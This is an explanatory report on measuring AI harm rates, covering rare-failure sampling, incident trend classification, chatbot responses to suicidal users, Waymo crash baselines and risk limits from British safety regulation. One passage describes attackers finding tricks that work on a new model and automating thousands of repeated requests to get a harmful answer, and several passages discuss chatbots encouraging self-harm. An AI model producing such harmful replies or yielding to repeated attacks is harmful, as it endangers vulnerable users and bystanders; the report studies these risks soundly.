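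Their results also show that testing each request once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it was asked each one once and gave its most likely answer. When it was asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Innocent changes of wording mattered even more. One request had about a 1 in 7 million chance of getting a harmful reply from this model, while a paraphrase of it had about a 1 in 700 chance.

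Angell and colleagues used their measured probabilities to forecast the worst prompt in a larger set, which removes the need for the fixed sentence, and the forecast fitted well. But they had reworded 309 requests 25 times each, then split the resulting prompts at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts were paraphrases of ones in the test. This setup therefore avoided the very problem that Schwarzer and Niekum found. The method also requires access to a model's internals, and the researchers tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

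Other researchers focus on the prompts instead of the replies. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which kinds of input make a model fail, samples more of those, and corrects for the oversampling. It measures error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% to within about 1% of their value. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If 1 prompt in 10 produces a long reply, 1 in 10 long replies is very long, and 1 in 10 very long replies is endless, then the probability of an endless reply is 1 in 1,000, and each stage takes only a modest number of samples. However, their prompts are strings of words generated by a formula, and they warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often anything happens in real use.

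### Harms that these forecasts miss

Deployment simulation has the new model write one reply in a conversation that an older model conducted up to that point. A single reply can't show whether a more flattering model leads users to say more, come back more often and believe more of what they hear. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That is reassuring for faults such as invented facts, which a grader can see in one reply, but not for a dependence that grows over six months, because no test before release lasts that long. To detect such dependence, a company can only follow users after release, or release the model to a random group first.

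Attackers adapt, which breaks the assumption that future prompts will resemble past ones. The conversations used in a simulation contain tricks that people developed against the old model. Once somebody finds a trick that works on the new model and posts it online, a prompt that used to be one in ten million may arrive thousands of times a day. An attacker can also repeat the same request. If it succeeds 1 time in 10,000, someone who automates 30,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The average rate over all traffic is not relevant to such an attacker, and a better measure is how much effort an expert needs to get a harmful answer.

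Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately producing failures in order to count them may be dangerous when the failures are severe, even during testing. Sampling a rude reply a thousand times is harmless, but an agent with real access to a company's systems could do damage on the first attempt.

Catastrophes are the hardest case because the last step of deployment simulation is to check the forecast against what happened, and a catastrophe must never be allowed to happen. A clean record doesn't help much either. If a model handles 900 billion messages in a year without causing a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate is 3 in 900 billion, which still allows three catastrophes a year at the same level of use. Handling ten times as many messages each year would lower the bound per message but not the bound per year. OpenAI accordingly describes its simulation as an addition to red-teaming,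 in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and to targeted tests for rare and severe risks. Those methods can show, without counting disasters, that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack or that its safeguards withstood a skilled team for a month.

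## Comparing rates over time and against a baseline

A company or regulator can tell whether a deployed model's harm rate is rising by comparing it with the rate from an earlier period, measured in the same way. To judge whether the rate is high, they need a baseline, which is the rate for an alternative, such as human drivers or an earlier model.

### Separate trends for harm and exposure

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a way to track AI harms using public data. It starts with a question in a fixed form:

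**Among [subjects] that [are exposed to a risk], how many [harmful events] occur per [period]?**

Analysts who use the form must define the numerator and the denominator before they look for data, but they choose both definitions. They could ask about teenagers, conversations or companies, and each choice would give a different rate for the same harm. A very narrow question will match few records. For example, a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help leaves out every adult and everyone who survived.

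The analysts then estimate the total harm and the total exposure in two successive periods, and grade each estimate by its evidence:

- Tier 1: they read the figure from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
- Tier 2: they combine several partial sources, using incident databases to set a minimum for the harm.
- Tier 3: they ask experts for a plausible range.
- Tier 4: they abstain, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

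If harm grows faster than exposure, the harm rate is rising. Together with the trend in exposure, this gives four categories:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

When the evidence can't establish one of the trends, the result is "unclassifiable", as in three of the paper's five worked examples. One of these was about cyberattacks on large financial firms. Recorded breaches at those firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40%, but nobody knows how many attacks failed.

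The label "mitigating" is too reassuring because, as Mengesha and colleagues warn, total harm can still grow if exposure rises faster than the harm rate falls. They take the category as a sign that safeguards are working, but many new low-risk users could also lower the harm rate.

### Suicidal conversations in 2024 and 2025

Their main example asks how often chatbots respond badly to Americans who seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A bad response is one that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No company publishes that number, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from other figures. They estimated that weekly users of all chatbots in the United States grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's weekly users, the share of those users who are American, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic. They assumed that 0.15%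 of these people had a risky conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT in October 2025. They took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's test results: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
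| Conditional failure rate | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harm grew while the rate nearly halved, so the example counts as "mitigating". (The paper prints the last calculation as 3/1.7, which should be 1.7/3.)

The paper gives "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. These weights come from drawing many random values for each of the four estimates. Mengesha and colleagues judged that the harm figures might be off by a factor of 2 and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. With those ranges, the paper's formulas imply that the rate fell in about 82% of draws, rose in about 14% and was too close to call in the rest. The method then treats only the difference between the first two shares, 68%, as classifiable and divides it between "mitigating" and "escalating". The 58.6% weight for "mitigating" is therefore lower than the share of draws in which the rate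 fell.

#### Testing the result

The fall from 60% to 33% is less informative than it seems. The researchers calculated bad responses by multiplying risky conversations by the failure share, so dividing bad responses by risky conversations just gives back the failure share, averaged over the year. Those shares come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test, which doesn't represent ordinary traffic. If the models failed a tenth as often in ordinary risky conversations, there would have been 240,000 bad responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. A reply also fails the test if it breaks the company's rules for replies, which can be a much smaller fault than failing to discourage suicide.

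The direction of the trend is more reliable. Suppose that ChatGPT's failure share was 52% lower from August 2025 onward, the improvement OpenAI's clinicians found when they compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Suppose also that rival chatbots held 40% of the risky conversations and hadn't improved. The rate for 2025 would still have fallen to about 50%, from 60% the year before. OpenAI's separate estimate that bad responses to suicidal users fell by 65% in real traffic also suggests a decline.

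The growth in bad responses is less certain because it assumes that the prevalence measured in October 2025 applied throughout both years. If the prevalence had been 0.25% in 2024, that year would have had 6.7 million risky conversations and 4 million bad responses, the same number of bad responses as in 2025. The 0.15% also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, although the question is about everyone seeking support. It is a share of users, but the paper treats it as a count of conversations. It seems safe to conclude that ChatGPT became better at handling difficult conversations about suicide, and more people probably had such conversations. The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million aren't suitable as estimates of harm.

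Comparing whole years also hides a turning point. If American use grew steadily through 2025, the paper's own assumptions give these monthly averages:

| Period | Risky conversations a month | Failure share | Bad responses a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 330,000 | 60% | 200,000 |
| January–July 2025 | 750,000 | 60% | 450,000 |
| August–September 2025 | 1.2 million | 20% | 240,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 1.4 million | 8% | 120,000 |

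On these assumptions, there were fewer bad responses a month by the end of 2025 than in 2024. The paper reports that harm was increasing, but this is true only of the yearly totals. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

The incident databases added little. An automated search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matching harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's own statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A search of the OECD's monitor found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left only one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

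### Self-driving cars, where someone measures the distance

Mengesha and colleagues are most confident about self-driving cars, for which "mitigating" got a weight of 91%. American companies reported 537 crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles.

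A change in the reporting rules could explain much of that fall. Companies report these crashes under a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which at first covered any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that from June 16, 2025 the order raised its threshold closer to what the police expect of human drivers. The researchers judged 78% of the crashes reported earlier too minor for a reasonable person to report. If the new threshold removed that share of reports in the second half of 2025, and both halves of the year would otherwise have had equal numbers of reports, the rate under the old rules would have been about 9.0 per million miles. This is a rough upper estimate because the new threshold differs from a reasonable person's. But the paper allows for an error of only 10% in its crash counts,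 which is far too little to cover a change this large.

#### Waymo's rates and the human baseline

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes its mileage voluntarily. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with a baseline for human drivers:

| Crash | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
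| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the baseline rate. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, even though 3 is a small count.

To build the baseline, Waymo takes crashes recorded by the police in the counties where it operates and divides them by estimates of the distance people drove there. It then corrects for several differences between the two sets of data:

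- **Road type.** It leaves out freeways, because nearly all of its own driverless miles have been on other roads.
- **Location.** It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.
- **Severity.** Companies must report bumps that no driver would mention to the police, and 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. The comparison therefore uses only crashes with an injury or an airbag.
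- **Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries to compensate. It makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Both sides of the comparison also have to count the same thing. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has had one in 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and is then hit by a human driver has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles on both sides. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9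 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

#### An independent check

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, removed minor crashes from Waymo's total rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower (95% range 60–75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers.

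Waymo has a lower crash rate than human drivers in both studies, but the human baselines differ widely. In San Francisco, the human rate for injury crashes is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 on Waymo's page. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to location, since IIHS used the whole urbanized area and Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's own figure for its cars, 0.67, is still 47% below the IIHS baseline, which is the least favourable pairing for Waymo.

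IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other operator, because companies don't have to publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares types of crash, much as drug regulators compare types of reaction. In fairly severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the car behind about an eighth as often as the car in front, whereas human drivers were in each position equally often. This suggests that driverless cars are good at not hitting the car ahead, but without mileage we can't tell whether they crash more or less often overall.

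### Criticisms of the comparison

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation of fatal crash rates by Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they weren't directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, compared with one death per 80 million miles for American drivers. But with only two crashes, the true rate could be from about 0.15 to 4.5 times the human one. The calculation also counts vehicles in fatal crashes for Waymo but deaths for human drivers, the kind of mismatch that makes a driverless fleet look worse. Raifman thinks Waymo hasn't driven enough to show whether its cars are safer, and Waymo agrees. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that it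 will take about 2 billion miles.

About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, which could lower its injury rate because nobody is in the car to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good answer because crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries. But empty cars do affect comparisons of severity. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes above a minimum severity caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap.

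Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the comparison only partly addresses this. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Neither study could calculate rates by speed limit, because nobody publishes mileage that way. Waymo's weighting by location helps, since slow streets tend to be in the same parts of a city.

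**Software updates.** Liu also questions whether a record that combines old and new versions of the software is a good guide to the current one, and Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of its total, that pooling versions is normal in vehicle research, and that it tests every release. Resetting would leave much less data to work with. At its present rate, Waymo would have about 7 injury crashes in the 10 million miles after an update. If the update doubled the rate and 13 or 14 occurred, the increase would be barely large enough to rule out chance. Some faults wouldn't appear in a crash rate. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, which is dangerous even if no child is hit.

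**Control of the data.** Liu told Zipper that he hadn't seen an unbiased analysis and didn't have the raw data. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy Lee responded that he couldn't think of any obvious crash data that Waymo was withholding, though he agreed that outsiders should do more of the analysis. The IIHS study has since done some of that analysis, but it still relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. Missy Cummings of George Mason University also wants to know how often remote staff step in to help the cars. Waymo points to an outside audit of its remote assistance. The crash rate covers the cars and their human helpers together, so it might not hold if each helper had to look after many more cars.

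Koopman prefers deaths per person to deaths per mile, because cheap, pleasant robotaxis could lead people to travel more. Waymo says that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel its benefit. The arithmetic is more favorable to Waymo than that. If its cars have 80% fewer crashes per mile, each human-driven mile they replace removes 80% of a human driver's crash risk, and each extra mile adds 20%, so canceling the benefit would take four extra miles for every mile replaced. But a robotaxi that replaces a bus ride or a walk prevents few crashes, if any.

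#### Which human driver?

The human baseline includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards. One is a driver who is always attentive and unimpaired, which Waymo uses in some of its research. The other is Koopman's "careful and competent" driver, who also adjusts to the situation. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so there is no crash rate for them. Teoh and colleagues think it is fair to compare driverless cars either with how people drive or with how well people could drive, but they add that beating the average doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe".

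*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles in which a stricter baseline made little difference. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety features.

### A baseline for a chatbot

A robotaxi usually replaces a trip that somebody would have driven, so human drivers are a natural baseline. The right baseline is less clear for chatbots because a chatbot may replace a web search, a talk with a friend, a doctor's appointment or nothing at all.

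The previous model is the easiest baseline for a company to use, because the company has both models' conversations and can randomly assign users to either model. This comparison helps the company decide whether to release an update, but it is a poor guide to whether the product is safe. If each of five releases has a harm rate 10% higher than the last, the company might call every one of them about as safe as its predecessor, although the fifth release's rate is 61% higher than the original model's. The company should therefore also compare each release with a fixed older one.

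A search engine is a sensible baseline for dangerous information. Researchers could send the same 1,000 questions to a chatbot and a search engine, and have graders judge how much usable help each gave. If the chatbot gave dangerous help in 3% of cases, that would be less concerning if the search engine did so in 10% than if it never did. But a search engine doesn't flatter people or answer 300 messages in a night, so it can't serve as the baseline for delusions or emotional dependence.

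A baseline for human advisers depends on which humans are chosen, as it does for drivers. A trained counsellor corresponds to the careful and competent driver, and a worried friend to the average one. A company could ask counsellors and ordinary people to reply to the same difficult messages it uses to test its models, and have clinicians grade all the replies without knowing who wrote them. A failure rate of 9% would be alarming if friends failed 2% of the time and impressive if they failed 40% of the time. The comparison would still not account for a chatbot being available at three in the morning, when a counsellor usually isn't.

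Knowing whom people would otherwise have asked would help in choosing a baseline. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey from December 2025 in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. Only 15% of those people had used one from a healthcare provider. The right baseline is a doctor if most of the rest would have asked one, and no adviser if they would have asked nobody.

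The most important baseline for measuring net harm is what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. Comparing against it accounts for the harms the chatbot prevents as well as those it causes. Suppose 100,000 people in crisis talk to a chatbot, and without it 500 of them would have hurt themselves. If the chatbot stops 200 of those 500 but pushes 50 other people into hurting themselves, the total falls to 350. A count of bad responses would include the 50 cases the chatbot caused but not the 200 it prevented. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot, so researchers have to estimate this baseline from other people or other times.

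### Weekly shares and yearly surveys

OpenAI's 0.15% is a weekly figure, so it can't be compared directly with the share of all adults who have suicidal thoughts, which surveys commonly measure over the past year. Suppose a survey finds that 5% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year (an invented figure). That is over thirty times OpenAI's figure, but the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are less troubled than other adults.

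The two figures can't be compared, because one covers a week and the other a year. Even if the user base stayed the same, the share of ChatGPT's users who show signs over a year could be anywhere from 0.15% to 7.8%, depending on how often the same people reappear, so it could be far below the survey's 5% or well above it. Dividing the 5% by 52 doesn't give a weekly rate, since a person may have suicidal thoughts for months.

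The figures also count different things. Surveys ask every respondent directly about suicidal thoughts, while ChatGPT's figure includes only users who raise the subject in words that suggest planning or intent and are explicit enough for a classifier to detect. Someone who reports suicidal thoughts in a survey may never mention them to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's users also come from many countries and differ in age from any one country's adults. OpenAI says that emotional distress is universal in human societies, which is a good reason to expect some of it on ChatGPT but not a basis for estimating how much.

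A fair comparison would require asking users and non-users of similar age in the same country the same question about the same week. Even that would show only whether users were more distressed, not why.

### Did the model cause it?

A car is no more likely to be a Waymo because it is about to crash. But a person may well open a chatbot because they are in crisis. Loneliness or insomnia could also make someone both more distressed and more likely to talk to a chatbot at night. In the following invented example, the chatbot has no effect on anyone:

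| | People | Have suicidal thoughts in a month | Use the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 10,000 | 4% | 50% |
| Not lonely | 90,000 | 0.5% | 10% |

Among the 14,000 users, 245 have suicidal thoughts, or 1.75%. Among the 86,000 non-users, 605 do, or 0.7%. Users are two and a half times as likely to have such thoughts only because lonely people are more likely to use the chatbot. If the chatbot cut the number of users with suicidal thoughts by a quarter, their rate would still be almost twice that of non-users. A high rate among users could therefore occur whether the chatbot harms people, helps them or does neither.

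Comparing lonely users with lonely non-users would fix the problem in this example, but real people differ in many ways that no one records. A better approach is to find or create a difference in chatbot use that is unrelated to how people were already feeling.

A randomized trial is the most direct method. Researchers could ask a random half of the volunteers to stop using a chatbot for a month, then give everyone the same questionnaire. Rare outcomes require very large trials. If 1 person in 1,000 would have a suicidal crisis in the month without the chatbot, and the chatbot raised that risk by half, researchers would need about 78,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could measure a more common outcome, such as loneliness or hours of sleep, though a change in those wouldn't prove a change in suicides. It would also be wrong to assign people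 in crisis to a model that researchers suspect is dangerous. Trials of a new safeguard avoid this problem because the comparison group keeps the existing product.

Companies often launch features in one country before another, which can serve as a rough substitute for a trial. Suppose a companion feature launches in country A in January, and emergency visits for self-harm among teenagers there rise from 50 to 58 per 100,000 by June. In country B, which doesn't have the feature yet, they rise from 40 to 44. If visits in A would also have risen by 4 without the feature, the feature accounts for the other 4. The estimate depends on that assumption, so researchers would check whether rates in the two countries had moved together in earlier years.

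Age limits, such as the one for ChatGPT's teenage mode, allow another comparison. People just under 18 resemble people just over 18 in most respects, so a sudden difference in hospital visits between the two groups would be evidence of the mode's effect. Researchers would have to rule out other things that change at 18, such as leaving school, and teenagers who lie about their age would make any effect look smaller than it is.

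The order of events within a conversation can also help show whether the model contributed to harm. If most people who show suicidal signs do so in their first message, the model can't have caused those signs in that conversation, although earlier conversations might have contributed. If the signs usually appear only after hundreds of messages, that is more worrying, although people may have had suicidal thoughts from the start and taken time to confide them. Companies already have the logs to measure this, and could then replay the earlier part of a conversation with another model to see whether it goes differently.

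## How low a rate is low enough

Knowing a model's exact harm rate doesn't settle whether that rate is acceptable. OpenAI called conversations about psychosis and mania "extremely rare", at 0.07% of weekly users. Critics, including Raicu in *About Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), compared that rate with ChatGPT's 800 million users, which implies about 560,000 people a week. The Center for Countering Digital Hate wants safeguards that never fail.

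People on every side of this argument could quote the 0.07% figure, because it is a tiny share of users but a large number of people. With so many risky conversations, even a very reliable model will respond badly in some. The figure can't settle the argument, which is about whether to judge the danger to each user or the number of people harmed.

### Limits in other fields

Since 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces and industrial sites, has had an explicit answer to how low a risk is low enough. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts risks by the chance that they kill a given member of the public in a year.

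| Yearly risk of death | Band | What HSE does |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | Rules out the activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Between the two | Tolerable | Expects the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Usually asks for nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure exists |

For workers, the upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year. HSE calls these numbers guidelines and acknowledges that the upper limits rarely constrain industries in practice, because most have far lower risks. For comparison, a person's risk of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 per year.

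In the middle band, HSE deliberately favours safety by letting a company refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. A safeguard that cost £60 million and prevented 40 deaths each year would cost £1.5 million per death prevented. That is hardly grossly disproportionate, so a company would probably have to adopt it. If the same safeguard prevented only one death a year, the company could probably refuse it.

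HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements and discussion in Parliament, so it reflects a political decision rather than a theory of acceptable risk.

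The best-known limit in aviation is much lower. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets it at about one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a fault or combination of faults that would kill two or more people. A plane with 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophe about once in 10 million flight hours. For approval, engineers must also assume that any single part can fail and show that no such failure would be catastrophic by itself.

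This suggests a workable version of the demand that safeguards never fail. A chatbot company can't promise that its model will never give a bad reply to a suicidal teenager, but it can try to ensure that one bad reply isn't enough to cause a death, for example by having a separate classifier check each reply. If the model and the classifier each failed in 1 in 1,000 of these conversations, and their failures were independent, both would fail in 1 in a million. Independence is doubtful, though, since wording subtle enough to mislead one language model may well mislead another.

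#### Risks people choose

HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 is for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". People seem to accept much larger risks when they choose them, as smokers and climbers do. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, tried to measure the difference in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so accident records would reveal it. His figures suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit.

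Starr's numbers proved unreliable when Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted his data in *Revealed Preferences*. They found that risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones, though the second result was based on three data points. The two fitted lines crossed, so no single ratio separated them. An equally reasonable way of valuing electricity also cut its estimated benefit from about $1,000 per person to about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control affect what people will accept, but not by any simple formula.

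Psychologists then asked people directly. In a 1978 study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally considered the existing risks too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that existing levels show what people accept, though they allowed more risk where they saw more benefit. The group was small and unusual, but the objection to Starr doesn't depend on its exact answers.

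Chatbot risks vary in how voluntary they are. An adult who confides in a chatbot has chosen to, at least at first. A 13-year-old or someone becoming manic has chosen in a much weaker sense, and someone harmed by an attacker whom a chatbot helped hasn't chosen at all. The limit for harm to bystanders should therefore be stricter than the limit for harm to adult users, though Starr's factor of 1,000 is no guide to how much stricter.

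### One death per million user-years

Suppose a regulator applied HSE's lower boundary to chatbots and allowed one death caused by the chatbot per million user-years. With ChatGPT's 2025 figures of 18 billion messages a week and 800 million weekly users, the conversion goes like this:

- 18 billion ÷ 800 million × 52 = about 1,170 messages per user per year.
- 1 million user-years × 1,170 = 1.17 billion messages.
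- 1 death ÷ 1.17 billion messages = 0.85 deaths per billion messages.
- 800 million user-years ÷ 1 million = 800 deaths a year.

A company could truthfully advertise less than one death per billion messages even if its product killed two people a day, provided the product handled more than two billion messages a day.

The first statement is about individual risk, the chance that one exposed person comes to harm. The second is about societal risk, the harm to everyone exposed. HSE treats them separately because either can be unacceptable without the other. A limit on individual risk works well enough for a chemical plant with a few thousand neighbours. But among 800 million users, HSE's upper limit for individuals, 1 in 10,000 a year, would allow 80,000 deaths a year, and it is hard to imagine any government accepting that.

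HSE's limit on accidents with 50 or more deaths wouldn't help either, because it covers a single event, and the 800 people would die one at a time, in different countries. California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI models, has a similar gap. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the law's thresholds include death or serious injury to more than 50 people, but that it has no provision for adding up separate incidents.

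A low average rate doesn't always satisfy HSE. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, or nearly 40 people, which is below the "broadly acceptable" line. HSE still stepped up enforcement and publicity, because some of the deaths happened when landlords skipped cheap safety checks on their tenants' heating. These deaths were easy to avoid, and someone other than the victims had profited from the risk. The same could be true of some deaths linked to chatbots.

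A message is a much smaller unit than a flight hour, so a rate of 0.85 per billion messages is less reassuring than its closeness to aviation's limit of one in a billion flight hours suggests. Someone who flies 50 hours a year faces a yearly risk of 1 in 20 million from a failure condition at that limit. The chatbot user's yearly risk is twenty times that.

### Five possible rules

If a chatbot causes 100 deaths among 100 million users in one year and 200 deaths among 400 million users in the next, its death rate halves while the number of deaths doubles. Whether the company has done well depends on whether it is judged by the rate or by the number of deaths.

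| Rule | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 death per million users | Pass | Pass |
| At most 100 deaths a year | Pass | Fail |
| No worse than a rival with 0.4 deaths per million users | Fail | Fail |
| Rate must fall by 10% a year | No earlier year to compare | Pass |
| Must prevent more deaths than it causes | Pass if it prevents over 100 | Pass if it prevents over 200 |

A fixed rate gives users the same protection whichever company they choose. It puts no limit on total deaths, but a higher total doesn't necessarily mean more danger for each user. If two chatbots with 400 million users each merged, for example, nobody would be in more danger than before. A bigger weakness is that light users lower the average, which can hide a high risk to heavy users. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) avoids this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the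 one most exposed, instead of the average. One of its aims is to stop employers from claiming that a job is safe because they replace workers before anyone is exposed for long. A regulator of chatbots could likewise set the rate for someone who confides in the model every night.

A fixed yearly cap on deaths gets stricter as use grows. A cap of 800 allows one death per million users when there are 800 million users, and one per two million when there are 1.6 billion. This is reasonable because large companies can afford more safety. A safeguard that costs $80 million a year comes to 10 cents each for 800 million users but $80 each for 1 million. However, if the safest chatbot reaches its cap and turns new users away, they will go to a more dangerous one. A cap is also too lax for small products, since an app could kill 1% of its 10,000 users and still be within a cap of 100. The cap would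 work better if reaching it led to an outside investigation instead of a ban on new users, and if small products also had to meet a fixed rate.

"No worse than the baseline" is an established rule in European transport, where a new system must be at least as good overall as what exists. The rule makes sense for robotaxis because there are usable crash rates for human drivers. AI companies have more choice of baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists several in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model and rivals' models. It warns that small increases from one model to the next can add up unnoticed across the industry, a "boiling frog" dynamic that a fixed older baseline would prevent. Even then, meeting the baseline would not be enough where the old level of harm was high and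 easy to reduce. The rule also gives no useful standard for harms that barely existed before, such as a delusion built up over months of conversation with a chatbot.

Steady reduction is politically easier because nobody needs to agree on an acceptable number of deaths. It is also the easiest rule to apply to OpenAI, which published the fall in its rate of bad replies but not the rate itself. However, it favours companies that start with a high rate. A product that went from 100 deaths per million users to 80 would pass, while one that stayed at 0.1 would fail. HSE's version is better because the duty to reduce risk stops when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth, and an upper limit applies throughout. But any rule based on recorded harms also rewards a company for looking less carefully. If its classifier went from catching 90% of harms to catching 70%, the number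 it found would fall by 22% even if the true number stayed the same.

#### Counting the lives saved

The last rule has the strongest case and is the easiest to abuse. HSE accepts the basic argument. Electricity carries an individual risk of death of around one in a million a year, but it saves many more lives than it takes, through heating, lighting and life-support machines. The same argument applies to a chatbot that talks more people out of suicide than into it. Counting only the harms could even lead to more deaths. The chatbot in the earlier example stopped 200 people from hurting themselves and pushed 50 others into it. If its maker trained it to refuse all conversation about suicide, the 50 cases would disappear from the record, but the chatbot would no longer stop the other 200 people from hurting themselves.

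However, the people a chatbot harms aren't the people it helps. A family whose son died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him gains nothing from its having talked somebody else's son out of suicide. For much the same reason, HSE sets an upper limit on risk that benefits normally can't override. It starts from the idea that everybody has a right to some minimum of protection.

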